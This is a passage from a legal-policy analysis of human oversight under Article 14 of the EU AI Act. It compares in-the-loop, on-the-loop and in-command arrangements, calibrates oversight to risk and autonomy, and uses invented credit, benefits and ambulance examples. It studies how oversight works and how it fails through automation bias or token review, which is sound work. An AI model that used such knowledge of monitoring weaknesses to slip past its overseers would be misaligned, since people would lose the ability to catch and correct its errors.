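In the asynchronous mode, the person reviews logs or audits after the decisions have taken effect, then changes the system's future behaviour, for example by adjusting a threshold or having it retrained, but leaves past decisions unchanged. In the anticipatory mode, the person sets limits before the system acts, such as a list of things it may not do without permission. Baum and Laux count this as involvement in a running system, rather than ordinary design, only if the limits fit a specific deployment and people can revise them after seeing how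 the system behaves. They expect this mode to remain workable for AI agents that act too fast or at too large a scale for people to follow.

This scheme has a gap. In lending, a very common correction is to reopen a refusal after the applicant complains. This comes too late to be synchronous involvement, but it changes an individual decision, which asynchronous involvement does not do on Baum and Laux's account. Although one can treat the complaint as the start of a new decision process, as Baum and Laux may do, Article 14(4) includes the ability to "reverse the output", so a taxonomy for the Act could benefit from a category for such corrections.

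### Why oversight belongs on the loop

Baum and Laux argue that the human oversight required by law is a demanding form of on-the-loop involvement. They define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system consciously and is in a position to intervene, so as to substantially reduce the risks it creates. Someone whose contribution the process needs in order to run is part of what has to be overseen. Being able to intervene is not enough, because an untrained employee with a cancel button may never press it.

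A recruiter who approves 400 rejections in an hour is in the loop, since no rejection goes out without her click, but she oversees nothing. A trained colleague who watches for unusual patterns and can halt the tool may protect applicants better, even if most rejections go out without approval.

Baum and Laux contrast Article 14 with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts important decisions "based solely on automated processing". Article 22 is most naturally read as requiring a human to take part in the decision, and a person who approves the system's output without reviewing it might satisfy that wording. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. The contrast holds for the two texts but is weaker in practice, because Europe's data protection authorities have insisted since 2017 that human involvement under Article 22 must be more than token.

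One person may hold both roles. A loan officer who decides every application may also be the only person able to notice that the software undervalues self-employed applicants. Baum and Laux accept this but regard it as a design problem, since taking part in the process keeps her engaged and she may lose the distance she needs to criticise it. They suggest adding an independent overseer at a higher level, or designing the system to show her where independent benchmarks differ from her judgement. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework they both co-wrote, a radiologist corrects individual AI findings, a clinical lead can suspend the tool for affected patients, and a governance committee can limit it to certain patient groups.

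Overseers can also lose their distance from a system when it shapes how they think. Baum and Laux distinguish people who could reach the same judgement by independent means from people who think through the system. A judge who weighs a risk score beside the rest of the file belongs to the first group, while a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality display belongs to the second. Their example is an intensive-care doctor who has worked with an early-warning system for so long that its model has shaped her own sense of which patients are in danger. She can still override it, but her judgement is no longer a fully independent check. A loan officer trained for years on the software's scores could have the same problem, whether she is a gate or a switch.

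The claim that oversight always belongs on the loop does not fit the Act perfectly. The Act presents the two-person check on biometric matches in Article 14(5) as part of the oversight measures, but this check is an approval step before anyone acts on a match. Baum and Laux could reply that the two people stand outside the matching process and only control whether action follows. That reply works, but it depends heavily on where one draws the boundary of the process. They also say they are not trying to explain the Act's own terms. An authority can therefore accept an approval step as an oversight measure and still use their argument to ask whether the person approving can oversee anything.

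The distinction has started to spread. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of interfaces for overseers, uses it to tell apart different ways of arranging human oversight.

### Two scales of automation

Engineers have long preferred to describe automation with scales rather than loops. The best-known scale, from Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens's *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), has ten levels that describe how much a computer does in choosing and carrying out an action. The right-hand column gives the result of Baum and Laux's test for each level.

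| Level | What the computer does | The human's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Gate |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Gate |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Gate |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Gate |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Gate |
| 6 | Gives the human limited time to veto, then acts | Switch |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Switch, if the human can still correct it |
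| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | Switch, if the human can still correct it |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | Switch, if the human can still correct it |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the human | Out of the loop |

Between levels 5 and 6, the human role changes from approving decisions before they take effect to being able to stop them. Baum and Laux object that this is a change in kind, although it looks like one more small step on the scale. If a loan officer goes home early at level 5, all lending stops until the next day, whereas at level 6 every decision goes through without her.

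A higher level does not always mean less effective oversight, because the scale does not measure what the human can undo. Levels 7 to 9 differ in what the human is told. A bank at level 8 that can reverse any refusal within a day may give people more real control than a bank at level 6 with a ten-second veto.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also warned against rating a whole system with one number. They separated four functions (collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which can have its own level of autonomy. Lending software, for example, might collect and analyse an applicant's bank statements with no human help, suggest a decision, and leave the decision letter to an officer.

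The other scale has seven levels and comes from ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), the published version of the standard whose draft Griesel and Matschak discussed. With no automation, the operator fully controls the system, and with assistance, the system helps the operator. Under partial automation, the system performs some sub-functions by itself but stays under outside control. Under conditional automation, the system sustains its performance while someone stands ready to take over. A highly automated system performs parts of its mission without outside intervention, and a fully automated one performs all of it. Only the top level, for systems that can change their own goals or area of use, is called autonomy.

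The person who stands ready under conditional automation clearly acts as a switch. Elsewhere, the ISO scale gives little information about gates and switches because it mostly describes what a system can do alone. Software that can process a loan application from start to finish could count as fully automated even if the bank gives an officer two hours to veto each refusal. Article 14 refers to neither scale, so a provider that cites one should also state who can stop what, and when.

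### A credit system arranged in each way

Annex III lists software that evaluates people's creditworthiness, except when it is used to detect fraud, so a bank's lending software is normally high-risk. Suppose the software wrongly treats the lower income of people on parental leave as job loss, and scores one of them too low for a loan. The bank could have its staff oversee the software in any of these ways.

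| Arrangement | Who acts, and when | If the human does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | A loan officer decides each application after seeing the score, before the applicant hears anything | The application waits |
| On the loop, synchronous | The software decides, and an officer has two hours to stop each refusal | The refusal goes out after two hours |
| On the loop, asynchronous | The software refuses at once, and an analyst reviews the week's refusals on Friday | The refusals stand and the fault continues |
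| On the loop, anticipatory | The credit team sets limits on automatic refusals in advance and revises them monthly | The software keeps deciding within the old limits |
| In command | Managers decide which loans the software may handle and whether to keep it | The bank keeps using it as before |
| Out of the loop | The software decides and nobody can override it | Nothing changes, because nobody had a role |

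"Over the loop" could refer to two different rows. The PDPC uses it for the synchronous arrangement, with some power to adjust the software, while Serco's meaning is closer to the anticipatory arrangement or to management's role.

With an officer in the loop, the system cannot refuse an applicant until the officer agrees. She may notice the parental leave, or she may have dozens of files to review that day and follow the score. If she is ill, the applicant waits. Requiring her approval makes inaction safe only where waiting does no harm, and an applicant can lose a flat over a late answer almost as surely as over a refusal.

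The two-hour window protects the applicant if somebody looks at her case in time. In Friday's review, the analyst may find the fault and fix it for everyone who applies the following week, but Tuesday's applicant stays refused unless the bank also reopens her case. The credit team could have protected her best with a rule that sends anyone on parental leave to an officer, but only if it had anticipated such cases. Managers who see only monthly totals would probably never hear of her, though they might notice a drop in loans to women.

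An officer's formal role does not settle the bank's position under data protection law either. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that an agency that produces a credit score can itself be making an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. A bank that requires an officer's approval but expects her to follow the score may therefore still be subject to the rules on automated decisions.

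### Does Article 14 require or exclude a model?

Article 14 requires a human in the loop only for remote biometric identification, with some exceptions. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an analysis by the lawyer Krzysztof Wojdyło published by In Principle, reaches the same conclusion and adds one case outside Article 14. The Act bans using profiling alone to predict whether someone will commit a crime but exempts AI that supports a human assessment, so in practice a human has to take part. A provider of any other high-risk system may still conclude that its risks call for a human in the loop.

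Article 14 clearly excludes only the human-out-of-the-loop model, because no one can effectively oversee a system that cannot be overridden.

On-the-loop oversight is generally allowed, since a person can press a stop button without approving anything beforehand. Paragraph 4(d) is harder to meet because people must be able "in any particular situation" to decide against using the system or to set aside its output. According to the In Principle analysis, whether on-the-loop oversight is enough for this depends on whether the output is reversible. If a bank can undo a refusal, it would be enough to review selected decisions afterwards, such as those applicants challenge, ideally with regular spot checks. If an output is irreversible, someone has to examine each case before it takes effect. Wojdyło's example is software that monitors several thousand students during an exam and can expel one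 for cheating. Because the student can't sit the exam again, a person must review the case before the expulsion.

He still calls that on-the-loop oversight. Baum and Laux would call it in the loop if the software has to wait for the person's confirmation, and on the loop if it expels the student unless somebody objects within a minute. The label matters less here than how much time the person has to look, but a provider should choose between the two designs deliberately, because the second can expel a student while the invigilator is distracted.

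This reading seems sensible, though no authority has to follow it and it is not always obvious whether a decision can be reversed. A bank can reopen a refused €2,000 loan within days. It can also reopen a refused mortgage, but by then the seller may have found another buyer. Friday's review is therefore much easier to defend for the small loan, especially if the bank handles complaints quickly.

Human-in-command is probably not enough on its own. The In Principle analysis leaves open whether it could satisfy the requirement to interrupt the system, but rejects it for irreversible outputs. Even when outputs are reversible, managers who see only totals can't set aside a particular refusal, so somebody else needs that power. A provider also can't rely only on limits set before launch, because paragraph 1 requires people to be able to oversee the system while it is in use, and paragraph 4 requires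 them to be able to monitor it.

Having a human in the loop does not guarantee compliance either. The European Commission's text of paragraph 4(b) singles out automation bias in systems that give people information or recommendations for their own decisions, and these are the systems where a person makes each decision. A bank whose officers decide every application still needs software that lets them see why an applicant scored badly and reminds them that the score may be wrong.

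## How does risk set the amount of oversight?

Under risk-based regulation, a company's duties grow with the probability and severity of the harm that its product could cause. The AI Act applies this idea twice. It first sorts AI systems into tiers, and Article 14 requires human oversight only for the high-risk tier. Within that tier, Articles 9 and 14 require the provider to fit its measures to the risk of the particular system. Greater risk calls for more oversight, but the Act gives no figure for how much more, so the provider has to work out most of this itself.

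The definition of risk in Article 3(2) does not specify how to combine probability and severity. A provider should report the two separately, even if it also multiplies them to get a total, because systems with the same total can need different oversight. Suppose one system misdirects an ambulance once in 50,000 calls, and another gives one essay in 50 the wrong mark. If a misdirected ambulance is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong mark, multiplication makes the two systems equally risky per use. Yet hardly anyone would oversee them in the same way, because a teacher can mark an essay again.

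### Sorting first, then calibrating

Mahler (2022), in *Between risk management and proportionality*, described the 2021 proposal as using risk levels as thresholds, and the final Act works the same way. Article 14's oversight duties apply in full to a system just above the high-risk threshold but not at all to one just below it. Legal scholars often call this approach top-down, because legislators sorted systems into risk levels. Under the GDPR, by contrast, organisations largely assess the risks of their own data processing.

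An individual system's actual risk has almost no effect on whether the EU AI Act classifies it as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the uses in Annex III form an exhaustive list, and classification depends on whether the system's intended purpose includes one of them. A provider can claim an exemption under Article 6(3) by meeting one of four conditions, but there is no separate assessment of whether the system poses a significant risk. A provider of exam-marking software therefore can't leave the high-risk tier by proving that the software makes only one mistake in 100,000. It can use that figure only afterwards, when it decides how much oversight the software needs.

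The Act's fixed list of uses makes the tiers easy to apply but crude, because it treats accurate and careless exam-marking software alike. Ebers argues in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that risk-based regulation is the right approach to AI, that important provisions of the Act do not really follow it, and that careful implementation can fix this. The clause requiring oversight to be commensurate with risk, autonomy and context of use looks like a good place to start, because it lets an authority treat the two kinds of software differently.

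To match oversight to risk well, a provider needs more detail than a single risk score. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change breaks risk down into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and legal scholars have proposed a similar breakdown for AI. For software that decides on welfare benefits, the hazard might be a wrong refusal, the exposure the number of people who apply, and the vulnerability how badly a refusal hurts them. Two offices could use the same software with the same error rate, but if most applicants at one have no savings, that office has a stronger case for checking refusals before they go out.

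### From residual risk to oversight

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The European Commission's *Article 9* page lists the measures in order. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. Where appropriate, it must then add mitigation and control measures for the risks it cannot eliminate. It must also give deployers the necessary information and, where appropriate, training. Throughout, it must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it defined beforehand, so it should have at least some figures for the probability of harm.

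A hypothetical benefits office uses software that makes 100,000 decisions a year. The first version gets 5,000 wrong, partly because it mistakes maternity pay for a salary. The provider improves the data and corrects this fault, which reduces the errors to 2,000. The remaining errors are the residual risk that Article 14(2) singles out for human oversight.

Article 9(5) also uses the term "residual risk", but for the risk left after the control measures, and requires that this risk be "judged to be acceptable". Human oversight can be one of those measures, so the natural reading is that the provider makes this judgement after allowing for the errors the overseers will catch. If they catch 40% of the 2,000 errors, 1,200 are left, and the provider has to justify accepting them.

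Together, the two articles come close to a formula for the amount of oversight:

required catch rate = 1 − (acceptable errors ÷ errors that persist without oversight)

If 1,000 wrong decisions a year were acceptable, the overseers would have to catch half of the software's 2,000 errors. If the provider improved the software so that it made only 1,250 errors, the overseers would have to catch only 20% of them. Article 9(4) supports this kind of trade-off, because it requires providers to consider how the requirements interact and to strike "an appropriate balance" in implementing them. Providers should measure the errors without reviewers in place, because errors that reviewers had already corrected could make the software seem to need less oversight than it does.

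The weak point of the formula is the word "acceptable", because Article 9 doesn't say who decides what is acceptable or by what standard. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* borrows a standard from safety regulation, under which a company must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". The company has to keep reducing a risk until any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company should not deploy the system.

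That standard is workable, but it does not fully match the Act's text. For design measures, Article 9 refers to technical feasibility and does not mention cost, which sounds stricter. Teichmann also notes that the Act has no numeric thresholds for harms such as bias or loss of privacy, and expects regulators and standards bodies to develop them over time. Until they do, the limit of 1,000 errors in the example is the provider's own, and an authority could reasonably insist on 200.

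Human oversight may also have to address risks that Article 9 leaves out. Article 9(3) limits risk management to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, but Article 14(2) has no such limit. Suppose a large factory closes and thousands of people with an unusual kind of severance pay apply for benefits in the same month. The provider could hardly have designed for that, but a caseworker who notices a run of strange refusals can stop them.

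The right amount of oversight can also change over time. Article 9(2) requires the provider to evaluate new risks using data from the system's operation. If the office's error rate doubles after a change in benefits law, the existing review plan may no longer be commensurate with the risk.

### How much leeway does a provider have?

Griesel and Matschak doubt that this calibration can go very far, because every system under Article 14 is already high-risk. They see support for this in the Commission's 2020 White Paper, where they think all the examples of oversight involve heavy intervention. They also consider it "more than questionable" whether rules as flexible as Article 14's are appropriate in a high-risk environment.

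Part of this is clearly right, since a provider can't justify weak oversight of benefits software by comparing it with a spam filter, which is not in the same tier. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus that delayed Article 14, also narrowed the product route into the high-risk tier. AI that serves only convenience, user assistance or similar purposes no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Removing the mildest systems leaves fewer in the tier for which light oversight would be enough.

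But the high-risk tier is still very broad. Annex III includes software that marks exams, watches for cheating, sets life insurance prices, prioritises emergency calls, assesses the reliability of evidence, and helps control the supply of gas and electricity. These systems can cause harms as different as a wrong exam mark and an ambulance that never comes, so it would be odd if they all called for nearly the same oversight.

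The high-risk tier also includes systems with fairly little influence on decisions, because any Annex III system that profiles people is automatically included. The European Commission gives the example of software that looks for recruitment decisions that deviate from a company's usual pattern and evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics in the process. This profiling makes the software subject to all the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, when it might otherwise have qualified for an exemption. A monthly check might be enough for such a tool if the company does not use the results against individual recruiters.

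Griesel and Matschak's reading of the White Paper is also debatable. One of the White Paper's four forms of oversight was reviewing a rejected credit card application afterwards, which is not especially demanding. In the final Act, the words "as appropriate and proportionate" in Article 14(4) would have little purpose if every high-risk system needed the same intensive oversight.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues from the opposite side that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendments were more cosmetic than real. If she is right, a generous reading of the commensurate clause would be one way to lighten the burden without changing the law again. But this is mainly an argument about what the law should be, since the provider's costs are not a factor in the current clause.

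The narrow-leeway argument therefore works best as a starting point. A provider should assume that its system needs demanding oversight and justify any reduction with evidence about that system, such as low error rates or mistakes that are easy to reverse. The provider has considerable freedom to decide how its overseers spend their time, but much less over how many serious errors they may miss.

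### Does "effectively overseen" set a floor?

Under the formula above, if the software improved until only 900 errors remained, and 1,000 were acceptable, the required catch rate would be zero. Article 14(1) rules this out because it requires effective oversight however good the software becomes.

Article 14(4) describes what overseers must be able to do "for the purpose of implementing paragraphs 1, 2 and 3", and only "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider may give the overseers of a simple tool fewer controls, shorter training or a plainer screen, but it does not follow that the provider may leave them unable to do their job. A provider could object that if proportionality governs how it implements paragraph 1, it might also weaken what paragraph 1 demands. The objection has some force, but it confuses the means of oversight with the required result.

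Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a useful account of what that job requires. They take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold:

- causal power, meaning that the person can change what the system does or what follows from it;
- epistemic access, meaning that the person knows enough about the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it;
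- self-control, meaning that the person is able to decide on an action and carry it out;
- fitting intentions, meaning that the person actually wants to reduce the risk.

An overseer lacks causal power if they can only watch, if their stop button is broken, or if the organisation ignores their objections by default. Self-control can fail even when everything works. For example, if watching a fleet of driverless cars is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the oversight is no longer effective, and disciplining the employee will not fix it.

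These four conditions can serve as a minimum because all of them must hold, though the measures needed to meet them vary. As Sterz and colleagues point out, a factory robot might need a stop button or manual controls. For software that recommends university applicants, it might be enough that someone can set a recommendation aside and report problems to the provider. Proportionality can therefore affect which measures are needed, but it can't justify having none.

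No authority has to adopt this account, and Sterz and colleagues present it as only one workable understanding of effectiveness. It also leaves the height of the floor uncertain. In the benefits office, a caseworker who catches 5% of the errors and one who catches 80% might both meet all four conditions to some degree, and the Act does not specify which of them is effective. Before arguing about percentages, an authority should look for defects that put oversight below the floor, such as caseworkers having ten seconds per file or needing a manager's permission to disagree with the software, because these are much easier to prove.

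### Human involvement and the Article 6(3) exemption

Risk determines the oversight required, but under Article 6(3) human involvement also helps to determine the risk. An Annex III system is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing" the outcome of decisions. This is easier to show when people make more of the decision themselves. *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition* explains that software which improves a person's finished work, such as the language of a document, only adds a layer to a human activity, "with consequently lowered risk".

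The system counts as less risky because people are involved, so Article 14 no longer requires anyone to oversee it or to check whether those people are still doing what justified the exemption.

The European Commission tries to avoid this circularity by looking at the system's own task, which has to meet one of the four conditions, such as being narrow or preparatory. If software gives a benefits caseworker the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines, and the caseworker then assesses the claim from scratch, the Commission says the software's task could be preparatory. But if the software recommends refusing a particular claim, its task is not preparatory, even if the caseworker has to sign every letter.

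One of the four conditions for avoiding Article 14 requires human review, which Article 14 might itself have required. Software may compare finished human decisions with earlier ones and flag any that look unusual, as long as it does not replace or influence them "without proper human review". The Commission interprets "proper" as meaningful and comprehensive, so the reviewer has to look at the evidence behind the original decision as well as the flag.

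Other rules also limit the exemption. The Commission reads the conditions narrowly and treats connected components as one system, so a provider can't avoid the high-risk tier by splitting a benefits tool into five harmless-looking modules. The provider must document its assessment and register the exempted system, a requirement that the 2026 amendments simplified but kept. The profiling rule keeps most software that evaluates individual people in the high-risk tier, almost certainly including a tool that predicts whether a claimant is likely to find work.

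The loop matters most for software that handles documents. The exemption depends largely on what the provider intends the system to do, but the system's real influence depends on how caseworkers use it. Suppose a tool summarises claimants' letters, which its provider regards as preparation, and after six months the caseworkers no longer open the letters. If a summary leaves out a claimant's disability, it has probably changed the decision, although nobody has changed the software. The provider should at least reconsider its assessment when it learns of this, but without Article 14 it may have no one who would notice.

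### The invented benefits office

The benefits office from the earlier example shows why it matters how reviewers divide their time. The figures are invented. The software makes 100,000 decisions a year, of which 2,000 are wrong. In one plan, caseworkers spend five minutes on every decision. In the other, a separate program flags the riskiest 10% of decisions, which contain 1,400 of the errors, and caseworkers spend 25 minutes on each flagged decision.

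| | Quick review of everyone | Longer review of flagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions reviewed | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Minutes per decision | 5 | 25 |
| Total hours | 8,333 | 4,167 |
| Errors among the reviewed decisions | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| Share of those errors caught | 40% | 80% |
| Errors found | 800 | 1,120 |
| Errors left | 1,200 | 880 |

The longer review finds 320 more errors in half the time. If up to 1,000 errors a year were acceptable, the longer review would meet the standard and the quick review would not, even though the quick review gives every claimant a human check. More human involvement therefore does not always protect people better.

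The result depends heavily on how well the program flags the cases that contain errors. If the longer review catches 80% of the errors in flagged cases, it finds more than the quick review only when those cases contain more than 1,000 of the 2,000 errors. If the program flagged cases at random, the flagged cases would contain about 200 errors, and caseworkers would find only about 160. The result also depends on the catch rates, for which real trials of risk-sorted review are a better guide than an invented table.

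The other 90,000 claimants get no review, and 600 of them have received a wrong decision. If the quick review catches errors equally well in both groups, it would have corrected 240 of these decisions. Those 240 people are worse off without it, even though the result is better overall. The remaining 360 would have kept their wrong decision under either plan, and nobody knows in advance who is among the 240 and who is among the 360.

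The total also gives every error the same weight. Compared with the quick review, the longer one corrects 560 more errors among the flagged cases and 240 fewer among the rest. If the average error in the unflagged group does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as one in the flagged group (560 ÷ 240), the quick review prevents more harm. This could easily happen if the program is good at flagging small overpayments but misses people who have wrongly lost their whole income. The office should therefore flag cases by how severe an error would be as well as how probable it is. It might send every full refusal to a caseworker, which would also fit the Commission's view in 2020 that only a human should reject an application for social security benefits.

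The 90,000 may lose more than error correction. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) argues that human oversight can make decisions fairer by reducing error and bias, making a person answerable for the outcome, and bringing in empathy for someone's circumstances. Its example is a teacher who learns that a student's poor results come from an undiagnosed condition or from caring for siblings, and adjusts the deadlines. A benefits decision can likewise follow every rule and still miss a good reason for an exception. Such a decision would not be among the 2,000 errors, so the table doesn't include this loss. However, a caseworker with five minutes per file might not discover the reason either.

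The office can restore some of this protection with the hours it has saved. If it keeps the original budget of 8,333 hours, it can spend five minutes on each of 50,000 unflagged decisions and expect to find about 133 more errors. Or it can spend 25 minutes on each of 3,000 unflagged decisions chosen at random. This takes 1,250 hours and finds only about 16 errors, but it lets the office check whether the flags miss more errors than expected. If caseworkers found 48 instead, the office would have reason to think that the unflagged group contains about 1,800 errors rather than 600.

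### Can a scale measure rights?

Many people will object to this arithmetic. A claimant who loses her income because of discrimination has been wronged, and telling her that the review plan corrected 320 more errors for other people does not answer her complaint. On this view, fundamental rights should not be traded against each other or against caseworkers' hours, and the idea of "acceptable residual risk" makes sense for a machine part but not for equal treatment. Teichmann accepts that balancing AI's benefits against risks to rights takes political and ethical judgement as well as technical analysis.

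Lawyers usually reply that courts already weigh most rights. Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights allows limits on them that are provided for by law, respect the essence of the right and are proportionate. This reply is incomplete because some rights, such as the prohibition of torture, allow no limits, and when a software error restricts a right, no legislator chose that restriction.

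The requirement that oversight be commensurate with risk varies the effort put into protecting a right without changing the right itself. A city may send more police patrols to streets with more burglaries, but burglary is still a crime on the quiet streets. Similarly, a claimant whose case nobody flagged has the same right to a correct decision as everyone else and can challenge a wrong one in court.

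For the 600 people with undetected errors, though, this reply works only if they can find out that something went wrong. A claimant can still exercise her right if she receives clear reasons and can quickly get a caseworker to reopen her case. If the office tells her only that she does not qualify, she may never learn that the software misread her income. In that case, the office has reduced her right along with the review.

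## Does greater autonomy call for more oversight or permit less?

A more autonomous system usually needs more oversight overall, but people do not necessarily have to approve more of its decisions. The AI Act's requirement that oversight be commensurate with a system's autonomy can be read in at least three ways. The first is that oversight must increase as a system does more by itself. The second is that people may supervise an autonomous system less closely if testing and other safeguards increase to compensate. The third is that the kind of oversight changes, so that people set limits in advance and monitor the system's overall performance instead of approving individual outputs.

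The choice matters for software that handles emergency calls, which Annex III lists as high-risk. One version might suggest how urgent a call is and leave the rest to control room staff. Another might rank the calls and dispatch ambulances by itself. The provider of the automatic version needs to know whether Article 14 requires it to bring people back into those decisions.

### Why autonomy could require more

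Griesel and Matschak write that the requirements for human oversight "would have to increase" with a system's degree of automation. They treat this as part of proportionality and do not argue for it further. A good argument for it is that a person who carries out a step of a task can also notice mistakes, so automating that step removes a check.

Suppose software that ranks emergency calls dangerously underrates the urgency of 10 in every 1,000. If it only suggests a rank, the call-taker is still talking to the caller and corrects six of the ten. The dispatcher who assigns the ambulances corrects half of the other four, so two patients wait too long. If the same software assigns the ambulances by itself, all ten patients wait too long. To protect patients equally well, the provider needs other measures to stop eight of the ten mistakes, as many as the staff caught during their normal work.

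In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that risks to people grow with an agent's autonomy. They sort AI agents into five levels, from a program whose output does not affect what happens next to one that writes and runs its own code. They then assess how greater autonomy affects 14 values, such as accuracy and privacy. They conclude that it adds risk for privacy, safety and security, but expect both benefits and risks for efficiency, equity and a few others.

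One argument for more oversight is that errors accumulate when a system takes many steps alone. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 18% of its 20-step tasks with at least one mistake (1 − 0.99²⁰), if its mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them. A person who checks the work halfway through can stop an early mistake from spoiling the later steps.

Mitchell and colleagues draw on research literature, product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports. They did not measure harm at each level of autonomy, so their argument makes it plausible that risk rises with autonomy but does not show how steeply. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) repeats the claim and adds, citing earlier work by Fernández Llorca and Gómez, that people's sense of agency declines as systems become more autonomous. If that is right, a dispatcher who mostly watches may also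 be slower to step in.

The EU's own advisers take a similar view. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a statement of 16 November 2026, the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors and the European Group on Ethics recommend stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. However, they were advising on how fast Europe should deploy AI and did not set out to interpret Article 14(3).

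The clause gives some support to the reading that greater autonomy calls for more oversight, because it lists autonomy alongside risk. If autonomy mattered only where it increased risk, the word would be redundant, and courts usually avoid such readings. But the word would also add something if autonomy determined the kind of oversight and risk determined the amount, so this argument doesn't decide between the two readings.

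The more-oversight reading is hard to defend if "more oversight" means more approvals. If a dispatcher needed 30 seconds to approve each ambulance, patients would wait an extra 500 minutes in total for every 1,000 calls, and a 30-second delay could harm someone in cardiac arrest. The provider could do better by sending ambulances at once to calls the software ranks as urgent and having a dispatcher check only those it ranks as less urgent. All ten dangerous mistakes are among the less urgent calls, so the dispatcher would have the same chance of catching them without delaying urgent ambulances.

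Mitchell and colleagues want developers to avoid full autonomy, build reliable override systems, set clear boundaries for what an agent may do, and find ways to verify that it stays within them. They do not ask for more approvals as such either. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. An officer who had only the faulty screen and an "approve" button would have had much less reason to doubt the warning.

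### Can other safeguards make up for less oversight?

The trade-off reading goes back to the expert group's ethics guidelines. The group presented them on 8 April 2019, according to the European Commission, more than four years before negotiators wrote the commensurate clause. It wrote that human intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable, and that, all else being equal, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

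This has considerable merit in the ambulance example. A provider can run its software on 200,000 old calls and compare the rankings with what turned out to be wrong with the patients. It might find that the software ranks callers who speak the local language badly too low. A dispatcher who gets one such call a fortnight, and has 30 seconds for it, would probably never see the pattern. Testing can also let the provider fix a mistake before it affects any patient, whereas a dispatcher has to catch it every time it occurs.

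*Human oversight done right*, a policy brief on the draft Act, gives another reason to rely less on people. It points out that humans often can't judge the quality of an algorithm's recommendations and therefore fail to prevent harm. The brief proposes testing, for every high-risk use, whether human oversight prevents harmful outcomes, and giving decision-makers feedback on their past decisions so they can learn. If a test showed that dispatchers caught almost none of the software's mistakes, it would be hard to defend spending money on dispatchers rather than on better software.

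Yet the expert group described only what a system needs where people can exercise little oversight. It did not say that a provider who could offer good oversight may replace it with more testing. The phrase "all else being equal" also leaves open that a riskier system may need both more testing and more oversight.

The final Act fits this cautious version much better than a free exchange. Griesel and Matschak stress that its requirements for high-risk systems are cumulative, so meeting one doesn't excuse a provider from another. They consider it unclear whether a provider that exceeds the minimum on other requirements may do less on oversight, and think any leeway should be narrow. They find it easier to imagine weak safeguards elsewhere calling for stricter oversight. If a provider had too few records of calls from rural areas to test its software there, for example, dispatchers would need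 to watch those areas more closely.

The legislators did write one explicit trade-off into the law. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets the Commission limit specific requirements for products such as medical devices where sector law protects people at least as well. It would be odd if every provider could already make a similar trade-off on its own authority by testing more than its competitors.

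A provider may still choose among oversight measures, and good testing can guide that choice. If tests show that almost all serious mistakes concern callers with poor language skills, the provider can tell dispatchers to concentrate on those calls and spot-check the rest. This requires reliable tests, which are hardest to get for the most autonomous systems. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* objects that Riesen (2022), who defended fully autonomous weapons that reliably obey the laws of war, did not explain how anyone would validate that reliability. The Act does not cover military systems, but the same question arises whenever a provider uses test results to justify less oversight.

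### When stepping in causes harm

Increasing oversight as autonomy rises is hardest to defend for medical devices, because intervening can itself injure the patient. Griesel and Matschak report this argument from the lawyer Ulrich Gassner's 2023 work on human oversight of intelligent medical devices. For example, a patient may die if someone switches off the automated monitoring of vital signs during an operation. Griesel and Matschak also doubt that people are better than machines at decisions that require great precision or must be made very quickly.

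The European Parliament tried to write this concern into Article 14. Its amendments, published on EUR-Lex (the EU's online law database) beside the Commission's original text, changed paragraph 4(e), which covers the ability to intervene or stop the system. Parliament added that the stop should halt the system in a safe state, with an exception for cases where human interference "increases the risks or would negatively impact the performance", judged by the generally acknowledged state of the art. The final Act kept the safe state but left out the exception. Griesel and Matschak call this omission "not understandable" in view of the medical examples.

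The omission shows only that a provider can't claim a general exemption from the stop function by arguing that people would perform worse than the machine. A provider of accurate software could have invoked the part of the exception about performance almost every time, because most interference with an accurate system makes the result worse. The negotiators may have dropped it for that reason, or because they thought that a halt in a safe state, together with the words "as appropriate and proportionate", already covered the dangerous cases. They published no reasons, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

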